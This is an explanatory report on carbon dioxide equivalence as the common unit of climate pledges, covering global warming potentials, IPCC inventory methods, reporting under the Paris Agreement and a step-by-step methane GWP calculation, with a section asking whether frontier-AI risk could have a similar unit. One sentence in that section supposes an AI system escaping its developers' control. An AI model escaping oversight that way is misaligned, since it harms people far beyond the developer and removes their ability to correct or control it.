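# Carbon dioxide equivalence as the common unit of climate pledges, and whether AI risk could have one

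## What a common unit does for national pledges

Carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) is the unit in which countries add up their greenhouse gas emissions and state most of their climate pledges. They need a common unit because they emit different gases. Suppose one country burns coal in power stations, emits mainly carbon dioxide, and promises to cut those carbon dioxide emissions by 30 million tonnes a year. Another raises cattle, whose digestion produces methane, and promises to cut its methane emissions by 1 million tonnes a year. The tonnages alone don't show which country has pledged more.

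By weight the coal country's pledge is thirty times as large, but weight is a poor guide, since a tonne of methane warms the climate much more than a tonne of carbon dioxide does over the decades after its release. CO2e corrects for this with a conversion factor for each gas. The usual factor is the 100-year global warming potential (GWP100), which compares the warming influence of a tonne of the gas, added up over a century, with that of a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, puts the factor at 27 for methane from sources such as cattle. The arithmetic takes one line:

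1 million tonnes of methane × 27 = 27 million tonnes of CO2e

Carbon dioxide has a factor of 1 by definition, so the coal country's pledge stays at 30 million tonnes and is slightly larger. Over 20 years instead of 100, the IPCC factor for methane is about 80, so the cattle country's pledge is much larger, at about 80 million tonnes. The ranking depends on the period because the two gases stay in the air for very different lengths of time.

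### Short-lived and long-lived gases

Greenhouse gases absorb and re-emit the infrared radiation that carries heat away from the Earth. The IPCC glossary lists water vapour, carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and ozone as the main ones, and also includes human-made gases such as the hydrofluorocarbons in refrigerators. When people add more of these gases to the atmosphere, less energy leaves the planet than arrives from the Sun, and the surface warms until the incoming and outgoing energy balance again.

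Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that a gas or other agent causes, measured in watts per square metre. The planet warms in response, which offsets part of the forcing. Since the 1970s, the remaining imbalance has averaged just over half a watt per square metre. Because this imbalance persists across the whole globe, it added up between 1971 and 2018 to about 25 times the primary energy that human society consumed in those years, according to the IPCC, and 91 per cent of that heat went into the ocean.

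How much forcing a tonne of gas causes over time depends on the gas's strength and persistence. The IPCC figures imply that one extra part per billion of methane in today's air causes about 43 times as much forcing as one extra part per billion of carbon dioxide. The ratio by weight is higher still, because methane molecules are lighter and a tonne contains more of them. But methane's atmospheric lifetime is only 11.8 years. A one-off release shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size after one lifetime, 14 per cent after two, and between 1 and 2 per cent after fifty years. Nitrous oxide has a lifetime of 109 years. Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime, because land and ocean take it up at several different speeds. Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Demonstrating GWP* that a large fraction of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for millennia unless someone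 removes it.

These lifetimes matter most when emissions continue year after year, as they do from a herd or a power station. Take a herd of constant size that emits 1 million tonnes of methane a year. At first the gas builds up. But chemical reactions and other natural processes remove roughly a twelfth of the added methane each year, so the more there is, the more disappears, and the build-up ends once the yearly loss equals the yearly emission:

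methane in the air at balance = yearly emission × lifetime = 1 million tonnes per year × 11.8 years = 11.8 million tonnes

The herd's methane reaches 95 per cent of that level in about 35 years. After that, each year's emission only replaces what the air has lost. Carbon dioxide from power stations with constant output does not reach such a balance on any timescale that matters to policy, because each year's emission adds to most of what earlier years left behind.

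Lynch and colleagues used FaIR, a simple climate model, to compare how methane and carbon dioxide affect temperature. In one run, they added 4 million tonnes of methane every year for 200 years, close to the United Kingdom's average annual emissions between 1990 and 2016. In the other, they added the amount of carbon dioxide that GWP100 treats as equal. The methane concentration levelled off after a few decades. Most of its warming came early, although some slow warming continued as the climate adjusted. In the carbon dioxide run, concentration and temperature kept rising for as long as the emissions lasted.

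The next pair of runs held emissions steady for 50 years and then reduced them to zero over another 50. The methane concentration began to fall as soon as emissions did, and much of the recent warming reversed. With carbon dioxide, lower emissions only slowed the rise, and the temperature then stayed roughly where it was when emissions stopped. The model is simple and assumes a fixed methane lifetime of 12 years, so it cannot give exact real-world temperatures. But the contrast hardly depends on the model, because methane leaves the air much faster than carbon dioxide.

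A constant herd's methane keeps the planet warmer than it would be without the herd, and a smaller herd would let the temperature fall. But a constant flow of methane adds little new warming after the first decades, whereas a constant flow of carbon dioxide adds more every year. GWP100 counts each constant flow as the same number of tonnes every year, however long it has lasted. According to the IPCC, it therefore overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of 3 to 4, and understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of 4 to 5 over the source's first 20 years.

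Two pledges to cut emissions can also be equal in CO2e, and have a similar effect after a century, but differ in their effect on peak warming. *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis* (Collins and Frame, 2021), a set of slides on the IPCC's findings, compares three imaginary pledges. One country permanently cuts its methane emissions by 50 million tonnes a year. Another permanently cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 1,350 million tonnes a year, which is the same amount in CO2e (50 × 27). A third makes a one-off cut of 150,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. After 100 years, all three cuts have had a similar effect. The methane cut and the one-off carbon dioxide cut reduce peak warming by about the same amount, but the permanent carbon dioxide cut reduces it less because its benefit accumulates only gradually.

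### The treaties behind the pledges

Countries negotiate over climate change under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that aims to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding emission limits for industrialised countries, which covered several gases together and were measured in CO2e. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country instead writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The agreement's shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

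The IPCC supplies the science for all three treaties, but its most recent physical science report does not recommend a metric, on the ground that the right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. The treaties' member governments have chosen GWP100 for their reporting, with a slightly higher value for methane from an older IPCC report. UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, an overview of these decisions, compares the conversion factors to exchange rates. They allow the cattle country to leave its herd alone, close a coal plant, and still meet a pledge stated as a total. Governments can also add up everyone's pledges and compare the sum with what the temperature goals require. Even a percentage pledge needs a common unit if it covers more than one gas, because the emissions must be totalled first. Under President Biden, for example, the United States promised to cut its emissions by 61 to 66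 per cent by 2035, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

A single total hides the mix of gases inside it. NDCs frequently promise a level of CO2e for 2030 without specifying individual gases, so a reader cannot tell how much of the promised cut is methane and how much is carbon dioxide. For emission pathways that give an even chance of staying below 2°C, the IPCC reports that this ambiguity could make a difference of as much as 0.17°C, about a fifth of the warming still to come in those pathways. This upper estimate ignores which mixes are economically plausible, but it is large enough to matter when governments are arguing over half a degree.

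In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time and joined Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only countries outside it, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*. Earlier that month it had also begun to leave the UNFCCC. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the parties' yearly conference, which also sets the reporting rules, ended in Antalya that November without an overarching agreement, after almost 50 hours of extra talks. The delegates did adopt 46 separate decisions, by the count in Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. The lack of a joint political statement does not cancel the earlier decisions on how to report in CO2e, so countries can evidently keep a shared unit despite considerable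 disagreement about what to do with it.

### Five tests for a common unit

A common unit is a single measure in which people can state, compare and, where valid, add different countries' contributions. Governments might also want one for pledges on frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They might pledge to reduce the risks of these systems for two reasons. First, a cyberattack or weapon that such a system helped to create, or a system that had escaped its developers' control, could harm people far beyond the country that built the system. Second, a government that restrains its own developers bears the burden while other countries share the benefit.

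The following five tests are original to this report, not a standard from the climate treaties. They apply equally to CO2e and to any candidate unit for AI, such as the amount of computation used to train a system.

1. The thing must be countable. Someone has to be able to put a number on it, by measurement or by calculation. Nobody captures the methane from every cow. A government can multiply the number of cattle by an average emission per animal, which the IPCC glossary calls an emission factor, and the result is as good as the average.

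2. Amounts must add up. Two units from two places should do about twice what one unit does. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Chile has the same effect on global temperature as a tonne from Poland. Methane also lasts long enough to spread around the globe. Most other short-lived pollutants that affect the climate, soot among them, stay up for only days to weeks, the IPCC explains, and their effects are more regional. A world total for soot, in tonnes, would say much less about the damage.

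3. The conversion factors must be defensible. If a unit covers unlike things, a country that dislikes the result should still be able to see what the factor measures and why that is a sensible thing to measure. The IPCC attaches an uncertainty of plus or minus 11 to the factor of 27 for methane, and better science can narrow that range. The step from 27 to 80 is another matter. It comes from choosing 20 years over 100, and no measurement will settle which period governments ought to care about.

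4. Amounts must be attributable to a country. A power station and a herd both stand on somebody's territory, which makes this look easy. It gets harder if a company from one country owns the plant, another country hosts it and customers in several more buy what it makes. The unit then needs a rule that assigns each amount to one country and counts it only once.

5. Others must be able to check the amounts. A rival government or an independent researcher should be able to arrive at roughly the same figure, from evidence that the pledging country does not wholly control. It helps if countries publish the parts as well as the total. They almost always specify each gas separately in their emission inventories, as Lynch and colleagues note, so anyone who objects to GWP100 can redo the sum with other factors.

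A unit that does badly on one test can still have some use, depending on the test. If amounts do not add up, governments may still be able to use the unit to rank countries, but not to compare their combined effort with a global goal. If the conversion factors are arbitrary, a country can still track its own progress in each component. If amounts are hard to check, the damage to a pledge between rivals is greater, because each government has to bear the burden of its own restraint while taking the other's on trust.

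## Counting emissions under the IPCC inventory guidelines

Governments have to count greenhouse gases before anyone can weight them. Each does this in a national inventory, a yearly account of the gases its country emits and removes. Most of the figures are calculated, as with the cattle country's methane.

### Sectors, factors and tiers

The IPCC's 2006 Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, which the Paris Agreement's reporting rules require countries to use, contain formulas and default figures for each sector of the economy. The UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) gives the latest totals for the Annex I parties, which are the industrialised countries and former Soviet-bloc economies listed in an annex to the convention. Excluding the United States, which sent no data, they emitted 8.85 billion tonnes of CO2e in 2024. Energy accounted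 for 6.89 billion tonnes, agriculture for 0.84, industrial processes for 0.80 and waste for 0.32. Forests and other land absorbed a net 1.59 billion tonnes, so countries report one total without land use and another with it.

For most sources the calculation has the same form, in which activity data means something that officials already count, such as tonnes of coal or head of cattle:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

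The IPCC's default figures for ordinary bituminous coal are 25.8 gigajoules of energy per tonne and 94.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule. A power station that burns 2 million tonnes of this coal in a year therefore emits about 4.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This estimate is fairly reliable because nearly all the carbon in the coal leaves the chimney as carbon dioxide and the operator knows how much coal it bought. Methane emissions are harder to estimate, because a cow's depend on her diet and milk yield, and a gas well's depend on whether a valve was left open.

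The IPCC therefore offers methods at three levels of detail, which it calls tiers. Tier 1 combines national statistics with a default factor for the world or a region. In Tier 2 the country replaces the default with a factor based on its own fuels, animals or soils. Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements at individual sites. The higher tiers cost more, so the IPCC asks countries to concentrate on the categories that matter most, which it calls key categories. To find them, officials rank the sources and sinks by size and go down the list until they have covered 95 per cent of the total. The Paris rules let developing countries that need the flexibility stop at 85 per cent. A country should normally use Tier 2 or 3 for its key categories and can use Tier 1 for the rest.

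In 2019 the IPCC added a Refinement, which updates parts of the 2006 Guidelines without replacing them. It has newer default factors for livestock and for leaks from oil and gas production, methods for some sources that had none in the earlier volumes, and more detailed advice on comparing an inventory with measurements of the atmosphere. Countries can choose whether to use it, so two governments can both follow the rules and still apply different default factors to the same kind of cattle.

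### One dairy herd, two methods

The 2006 Guidelines give a default factor for Western Europe of 117 kilograms of methane per dairy cow per year from digestion. Using this factor, a country with 1 million dairy cows would report 117,000 tonnes a year, and it would report emissions from manure separately.

For a Tier 2 estimate, officials work out how much energy the cows eat and what share of it they lose as methane. Suppose surveys find that an average cow eats 21 kilograms of dry feed a day. At the IPCC's default energy content of 18.45 megajoules per kilogram, she takes in 387 megajoules. For high-yielding cows on good feed, a reasonable loss is 6 per cent, and a kilogram of methane contains 55.65 megajoules:

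387 × 0.06 × 365 ÷ 55.65 ≈ 152 kilograms of methane per cow per year

| Method | Methane per cow (kg a year) | Herd total (tonnes of methane) | Million tonnes of CO2e, at a factor of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default factor, 2006 Guidelines | 117 | 117,000 | 3.2 |
| Default factor, 2019 Refinement | 126 | 126,000 | 3.4 |
| Country-specific factor | 152 | 152,000 | 4.1 |

Switching from the 2006 default to the country's own factor raises the estimate by 30 per cent, or nearly 1 million tonnes of CO2e, for the same herd. Smaller cows would have lowered it slightly. If they ate 15 kilograms a day and lost 6.3 per cent of their feed energy as methane, the same formula would give 114 kilograms, just below the default.

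The choice of method also determines which policies a government gets credit for. Suppose farmers give every cow a feed additive that reduces methane emissions by 30 per cent. The country-specific total falls by about 46,000 tonnes. The default total stays at 117,000 tonnes because it depends only on the number of cows, so a government that uses it can lower its reported figure only by reducing the herd.

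### Uncertainty and revised years

Countries attach a range to each estimate, normally one that should contain the true value with 95 per cent probability. For cattle digestion, the IPCC considers a default factor unlikely to be accurate to better than plus or minus 30 per cent, and thinks it could be off by 50. It expects about 20 per cent for a Tier 2 factor. If the count of cows is good to 5 per cent and the default factor to 30, the two combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

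√(5² + 30²) ≈ 30 per cent

The better cattle count barely narrows the range for the hypothetical herd, which is about 81,000 to 153,000 tonnes. The country-specific result is just inside that range.

National totals are less uncertain, in percentage terms, than many of their parts, because independent errors partly cancel. Two unrelated sources of 100 tonnes each, both uncertain by 10 tonnes, add up to 200 tonnes with an uncertainty of about 14 tonnes, or 7% instead of 10%. Errors in the same direction do not cancel. If the standard factors omit a common kind of leak, estimates for all the sites with that leak will be too low, and adding them together will not remove the error.

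A pledge usually concerns the change between two years, so an emission factor that is 30 per cent too low in both years still gives the right percentage cut. But the error can change over time. Suppose the country replaces its 1 million cows with 800,000 larger ones, and the real emission per cow rises from 117 to 146 kilograms. The herd emits about as much methane as before, but an inventory based on the fixed default records a fall of 20 per cent.

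The IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation puts the uncertainty in global emissions at about 8 per cent for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, 30 per cent for methane, 60 per cent for nitrous oxide and 70 per cent for carbon dioxide from land use, at a 90 per cent confidence level. The UN Environment Programme estimates 2025 world emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2e, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That is 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference too small, given these uncertainties, to show whether emissions are falling.

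When a country adopts a better method, it has to recalculate earlier years as well, back to 1990 in most cases. Otherwise a change in the method would look like a change in emissions. The UNFCCC reports that 41 Annex I parties revised their 1990 figures in the 2026 round. Without land use, the revision was below 1 per cent for 35 of them, and the combined total for 1990 fell from 12.84 to 12.82 billion tonnes. The United Kingdom made the largest change, a reduction of 2.28 per cent, or about 18 million tonnes. If a pledge is stated as a percentage of a past year's emissions, such a revision can change its baseline after the government has made it. A promise to halve British emissions from their 1990 level would now allow about 9 million tonnes a year less than under the previous inventory, though the same improvements may also lower the figures for recent years. Revisions can be larger when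 land use is included. Finland's 1990 total fell by 12.95 per cent and Iceland's by 12.62 per cent.

### What the totals leave out

A country counts the emissions that occur on its territory and in the offshore areas under its jurisdiction. The nationality of the owner or customer makes no difference. If a foreign company runs a cement works in Poland and sells the cement to Germany, Poland counts the emissions. This rule assigns each tonne to one country, usually the one whose government can regulate the plant.

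Journeys between countries do not fit the rule well. Fuel for international flights and voyages is as countable as any other, but the countries that supply it record it on a separate line outside their national totals. Domestic flights count towards the total. International aviation and shipping together cause roughly 2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. For Annex I parties, these emissions rose both from 1990 to 2024 and in the latest year.

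Imported goods are a larger omission from the buyer's inventory, although their emissions do appear in the producer's. If a country closes a steelworks that emitted 5 million tonnes a year and buys the same steel abroad, its inventory falls by 5 million tonnes, even if the foreign works emits just as much. Peters, Minx and colleagues (2011), in *Growth in emission transfers via international trade from 1990 to 2008*, estimated that producing traded goods and services caused 20 per cent of world carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 and 26 per cent in 2008. Researchers can reassign these emissions to the consumers, but they need trade data and a model of each supply chain to do so, which makes the results easier to dispute than a count of the coal burned at home.

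Some pollutants that affect the climate, including soot and the gases that form ozone, are also missing from the CO2e totals. The IPCC is preparing a methodology report for 2027 on these short-lived climate forcers, including nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. It opened the second draft to governments and experts from 31 August to 25 October 2026. *Update from the IPCC Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas inventories (TFI)* (Enoki, 2026) lists the next author meeting for 8–11 December. Member governments have yet to approve the report. A companion volume on carbon removal and storage is at an earlier stage.

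According to the outline of the IPCC's *2027 Methodology Report on Inventories for Short-lived Climate Forcers*, countries will report yearly national emissions of each substance separately, in mass units rather than CO2e. That suits pollutants whose effect depends on where they are emitted, but a government still won't be able to exchange a cut in soot for a cut in carbon dioxide within a single total. Third World Network reports that governments disagreed in 2024 over whether to include fine particles and hydrogen, and over the report's title and status. The agreed title dropped the proposed description of the report as a supplement to the 2006 Guidelines.

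### Where measurements and models disagree

Aircraft and satellites can detect methane without help from the companies or governments on the ground. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from six American oil and gas regions with simulations of the leaks too small for the aircraft to detect. It estimates that on average 2.95 per cent of the gas produced in these regions escaped, about three times the rate in the official US inventory. Regional averages ranged from 0.75 per cent to 9.63 per cent.

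The six regions supplied 52 per cent of onshore oil but only 29 per cent of gas in the United States, so their average alone does not justify tripling the national figure. Still, the 95 per cent range around that average is only 2.79 to 3.14 per cent, so the gap between it and the national figure is much too wide to be noise. The gap exists partly because a few sites leak far more than the rest. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2 per cent of well sites caused more than half of well-site emissions. An inspector who averages measurements from a few dozen wells will probably miss the worst ones, and an emission factor based on that average applies the error to every well in the country.

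An inventory with this fault can pass every check on its arithmetic. Measurements from the air also have weaknesses. A plane passes over for only a few moments, a satellite may miss small or intermittent leaks, and it is hard to separate the methane of a gas field from that of a nearby landfill or herd. The two kinds of evidence work best together, and the United Kingdom and Switzerland already compare their inventories with atmospheric measurements, though the Paris rules do not require it.

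The disagreement over forests is mainly about which carbon uptake counts as caused by people. Under the IPCC's inventory method, all emissions and removals on managed land count as the result of human activity. If a managed forest grows faster because the air contains more carbon dioxide, the country can usually count the extra uptake as its own removal. In global carbon models, the effects of felling, planting and regrowth count as human, but the extra growth counts as natural. Countries also class far more forest as managed than the models do.

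*Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways for assessing countries' climate progress* (Grassi, Stehfest and colleagues, 2021) puts the resulting gap between national inventories and global models at about 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, with the inventories lower. That is nearly a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. Better satellites would not close the gap, because even with identical data on every tree, the inventories and models would differ in which emissions and removals they attribute to people. Anyone comparing the sum of national inventories with a global model's pathway has to convert one definition into the other first, or countries will appear closer to the goal than they are.

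### Who reports, and who checks

Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a biennial transparency report, which describes progress on its pledge and includes an emissions inventory. The first reports were due at the end of 2024. By November 2026, 140 of the 194 parties had submitted one, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The delegates in Antalya never adopted that text, but its count is consistent with the 137 given three weeks earlier in WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). WAM also says the reports cover about 85 per cent of global emissions, so most of the missing countries must be small emitters.

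Many of those countries are not legally late, because the least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) counts only 14 parties that had yet to make a mandatory submission in July 2026. The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026.

Compiling an inventory can be difficult for a poor country. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than twenty parties say they rely heavily on foreign consultants for tasks such as this. Many also depend on a few trained staff and lose their experience when those people leave. This affects the quality of the figures as well as whether they are on time, since a country-specific factor needs years of data from people who know the farms or the fuel.

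After a country files its report, a team of experts from other countries reviews it. The team checks whether the officials followed the agreed methods, documented their choices and kept the years consistent, and recommends improvements. It does not take its own measurements, and the rules bar it from judging whether the pledge is ambitious enough. The reviewers usually meet the officials in person. Of the first 40 reviews in UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025), 35 took place in the country concerned. By November 2026 the number of reviews had reached 112.

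Other governments can then ask questions. In June 2026, 37 countries including China presented their reports in Bonn, and the UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026) counts 148 written questions from 25 parties. Nobody can fine a country for a poor answer or a missing report, because the compliance committee works through letters, reminders and offers of help.

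The United States has tested this system by missing the reporting deadline two years in a row. The Environmental Protection Agency, which used to compile the American inventory, missed the April 2025 deadline and did not publish the report, for the first time in nearly 30 years, according to CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report*. CBS News obtained the data itself. In 2026 the government again missed the deadline. By 7 August, the UN's tables showed filings from 42 of the 43 Annex I parties, including Russia and Ukraine, but none from the United States. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2026), the country was still obliged to report because its withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect only in February 2027.

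Researchers at the University of Maryland produced a substitute, the *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, which follows the agency's earlier methods but has no official standing. It reports that land use offset 906.5 million tonnes in 2024, or 14.6 per cent of gross emissions, which implies a gross total of about 6.2 billion tonnes of CO2e. The UN's combined figure for Annex I parties now omits the United States, the largest emitter among them, whose total equals 70 per cent of what all the others emitted together. The omission matters even more for 2025, when the United States was the only major economy whose emissions increased dramatically, according to the UN's global assessment as reported in KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026).

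Outsiders could do this because the methods are public and much of the data was too. However, the Environmental Protection Agency has proposed to end most of the programme under which more than 8,000 power plants, factories and fuel suppliers report their emissions, according to International Business Times' *US Moves To Scrap Emissions Reporting By Polluters*. These sites account for 85 to 90 per cent of US emissions, and their reports feed into the national inventory. Without these reports, researchers could still estimate carbon dioxide from fuel statistics, but for many industrial sources, where a plant's own records are hardest to replace, they would have to use averages.

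## Calculating a global warming potential

A national inventory lists methane in tonnes of methane. Officials convert these tonnes to CO2e by multiplying them by a factor, which the IPCC calculates from how strongly methane and carbon dioxide each trap heat and how quickly each leaves the air. Anyone with the IPCC's inputs can reproduce the factor on a pocket calculator.

### The formula

The calculation starts with a pulse, meaning one kilogram of gas that enters the air all at once. The pulse's absolute global warming potential (AGWP) is the radiative forcing it causes, added up over a chosen number of years, the time horizon. The IPCC's *Anthropogenic and Natural Radiative Forcing Chapter 8 Supplementary Material*, a technical annex to its Fifth Assessment Report of 2013, gives the formula:

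AGWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ A × R(t) dt

Here A is the radiative efficiency, the forcing from each kilogram of the gas in the air. R(t) is the fraction of the pulse still in the air after t years, and H is the time horizon. The global warming potential is the ratio of two such sums:

GWP(H) = AGWP(H) of the gas ÷ AGWP(H) of carbon dioxide

The units cancel, which leaves a plain number. Myhre, Shindell and colleagues (2013), in *Anthropogenic and Natural Radiative Forcing*, the chapter to which the annex belongs, interpret it as the total energy that a gas adds to the climate system, relative to carbon dioxide. They find the name somewhat misleading, because equal GWPs do not mean equal temperatures, and think "relative cumulative forcing index" would be more accurate. (A different metric, the global temperature-change potential, compares temperatures directly.)

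Most gases decay at a roughly constant rate, so that R(t) = e^(−t/τ), where τ is the lifetime. The integral then has a simple solution:

AGWP(H) = A × τ × (1 − e^(−H/τ))

A × τ is the total forcing the pulse would cause over all time, and the term in brackets is the fraction of that total occurring within H years.

### Methane, step by step

Scientists usually state radiative efficiency for a change in concentration. In the IPCC's *Lifetimes Radiative Efficiencies and Metric values* (2014), a table from the same assessment, one extra part per billion of methane causes 0.000363 watts per square metre of forcing. The formula needs a value per kilogram. Parts per billion count molecules, so the conversion uses the molecular weights of air (28.97) and methane (16.04), along with the mass of the atmosphere:

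0.000363 × (28.97 ÷ 16.04) × 10⁹ ÷ (5.1352 × 10¹⁸ kg) = 1.277 × 10⁻¹³ W/m² per kg

The result is tiny because it averages the forcing from one kilogram over the planet's whole surface. The figure for carbon dioxide is even smaller, 1.75 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a kilogram of methane traps about 73 times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon dioxide while both are in the air.

That covers only the heat that methane itself traps. As methane breaks down, it also helps to form ozone and adds water vapour to the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather. Both are greenhouse gases, so the IPCC adds 50 per cent of the direct effect for ozone and 15 per cent for water vapour, which multiplies the efficiency by 1.65.

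The lifetime also needs a correction. Methane leaves the air mainly by reacting with hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule that forms in sunlight. Extra methane uses up some of the hydroxyl, so all the methane in the air lasts a little longer. The IPCC (2007) put methane's average lifetime at 8.7 years, but calculated that a pulse takes 12 years to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size. GWP calculations use the longer figure, which the Fifth Assessment Report raised to 12.4 years.

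With these inputs, the sum for 100 years is:

1.277 × 10⁻¹³ × 1.65 × 12.4 × (1 − e^(−100/12.4)) = 2.61 × 10⁻¹²

2.61 × 10⁻¹² ÷ 9.17 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 28.5

The divisor is the AGWP of carbon dioxide over 100 years. The IPCC gives the factor as 28, so its unrounded result must be just under 28.5. Rounding the efficiency to 1.28 × 10⁻¹³ before multiplying gives 29.

Over 20 years, the bracket falls from almost 1 to 0.80, and carbon dioxide has a smaller AGWP:

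2.09 × 10⁻¹² ÷ 2.49 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 84

Extending the time horizon from 20 to 100 years raises methane's AGWP by only a quarter, because most of the methane has gone after the first 20 years. Carbon dioxide's AGWP, which is the divisor, grows by a factor of 3.7, so methane's GWP falls from 84 to 28.

The choice of horizon affects the factors of other gases differently. Nitrous oxide lasts about a century, and its factor is almost the same over 20 years (264) as over 100 (265). Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment, lasts for thousands of years, so its factor rises from 17,500 over 20 years to 23,500 over 100.

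### Why carbon dioxide needs four terms

Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime, so the IPCC describes the decay of a pulse with a sum of terms:

R(t) = 0.2173 + 0.2240 e^(−t/394.4) + 0.2824 e^(−t/36.54) + 0.2763 e^(−t/4.304)

The formula divides the pulse into four portions. About 28 per cent leaves the air with a time scale of 4 years, another 28 per cent with one of 37 years, and 22 per cent with one of 394 years. In the formula, the remaining 22 per cent never leaves. The portions come from fitting a curve to the average of several carbon-cycle models, and they do not correspond to separate physical stores of carbon. The models were compared by simulating the release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon into the air at once.

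According to this formula, 60 per cent of the pulse is still in the air after 20 years and 41 per cent after 100. A gas with a single lifetime would lose the same proportion in every 20-year period, so if 60 per cent remained after 20 years, only 8 per cent would remain after 100. Treating carbon dioxide as such a gas would cause a large error in every other gas's factor, which is calculated by dividing that gas's AGWP by carbon dioxide's.

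Added up over 100 years, the formula gives 52.4 years. The pulse thus causes as much forcing in a century as a full kilogram would if it stayed for 52.4 years and then vanished. Multiplying by the efficiency of carbon dioxide gives the divisor used above:

1.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 52.4 ≈ 9.17 × 10⁻¹⁴

The portion that never leaves accounts for 21.7 of the 52.4 years. Over a 20-year horizon, the total is 14.2 years.

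The efficiency of carbon dioxide also depends on how much is already in the air. Its forcing follows a logarithm:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀) W/m²

C is the new concentration and C₀ the old one. At 391 parts per million, the level the IPCC used in 2013, one more part per million adds 0.0137 watts per square metre. At twice that level, an extra part per million would add half as much. But as concentrations rise, the ocean takes up a smaller share of each pulse, so more of it stays in the air. These two effects partly cancel.

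The factors for other gases will therefore change even if scientific understanding does not. Myhre and colleagues cite an estimate that methane's 100-year factor would rise by 10 to 20 per cent by 2100 if emissions follow a low or middle path. On the highest path, it would fall by up to 10 per cent by the middle of the century, because each additional tonne of methane traps less heat as the gas's concentration grows.

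### Five reports, five sets of values

The IPCC has revised the factors in each major assessment. *What is a Global Warming Potential?* (Gillenwater, 2010, since updated), a guide for people who compile emissions accounts, lists most of the values below. Figures in brackets cover 20 years, and the others cover 100 years.

| IPCC assessment | Methane | Nitrous oxide | Main reasons for the change |
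|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 1995 | 21 (56) | 310 (280) | |
| Third, 2001 | 23 (62) | 296 (275) | New AGWP for carbon dioxide; shorter lifetime for nitrous oxide |
| Fourth, 2007 | 25 (72) | 298 (289) | Methane adds more water vapour to the stratosphere; carbon dioxide has a lower radiative efficiency |
| Fifth, 2013 | 28 (84); fossil 30 (85) | 265 (264) | Methane's ozone effect doubles; carbon dioxide has a higher AGWP; nitrous oxide gets credit for reducing methane |
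| Sixth, 2021 | Non-fossil 27 (80); fossil 29.8 (82.5) | 273 (273) | Higher radiative efficiencies; shorter lifetimes; carbon-cycle responses for all gases |

Indirect effects explain much of the rise in methane's factor. The IPCC (2007) raised the addition for stratospheric water vapour from 5 to 15 per cent. With the 25 per cent addition for ozone, the multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.40, which alone would raise the factor from 23 to nearly 25.

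The step from 25 to 28 combines several changes. The ozone addition doubled, which raised the multiplier to 1.65. The lifetime rose from 12 to 12.4 years, while methane's efficiency fell slightly. For carbon dioxide, the 100-year AGWP had been 8.69 × 10⁻¹⁴ according to the IPCC (2007), and its increase to 9.17 × 10⁻¹⁴ lowered the factors of all other gases. Multiplying the ratios reproduces the new value:

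25 × (1.65 ÷ 1.40) × (12.4 ÷ 12) × (3.63 ÷ 3.7) × (8.69 ÷ 9.17) ≈ 28

The ozone term alone would have taken the factor to 29.5. *Improved Methane Global Warming Potential (GWP)*, from a team at Florida State University, puts it at 32, mainly because the team found that methane produces more ozone, most of it in the stratosphere, than earlier studies had recognised.

The global warming potential of nitrous oxide, by contrast, fell from 298 to 265 in 2013. The higher AGWP of carbon dioxide accounts for about half of the fall. The IPCC also began to count the effect of nitrous oxide on methane, which offsets part of the warming. For every 100 extra molecules of nitrous oxide, the air contains about 36 fewer molecules of methane, because nitrous oxide speeds up methane's removal.

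The IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report, revised the inputs for methane in 2021. It raised methane's direct efficiency by 7 per cent, shortened its lifetime to 11.8 years and lowered the efficiency of carbon dioxide by 3 per cent. These changes alone would have raised the factor from 28 to about 30. But with indirect effects included, methane is now estimated to cause about 43 times as much forcing per part per billion as carbon dioxide, which implies that those effects add only about 47 per cent, rather than 65. This lowers the factor to below 27.

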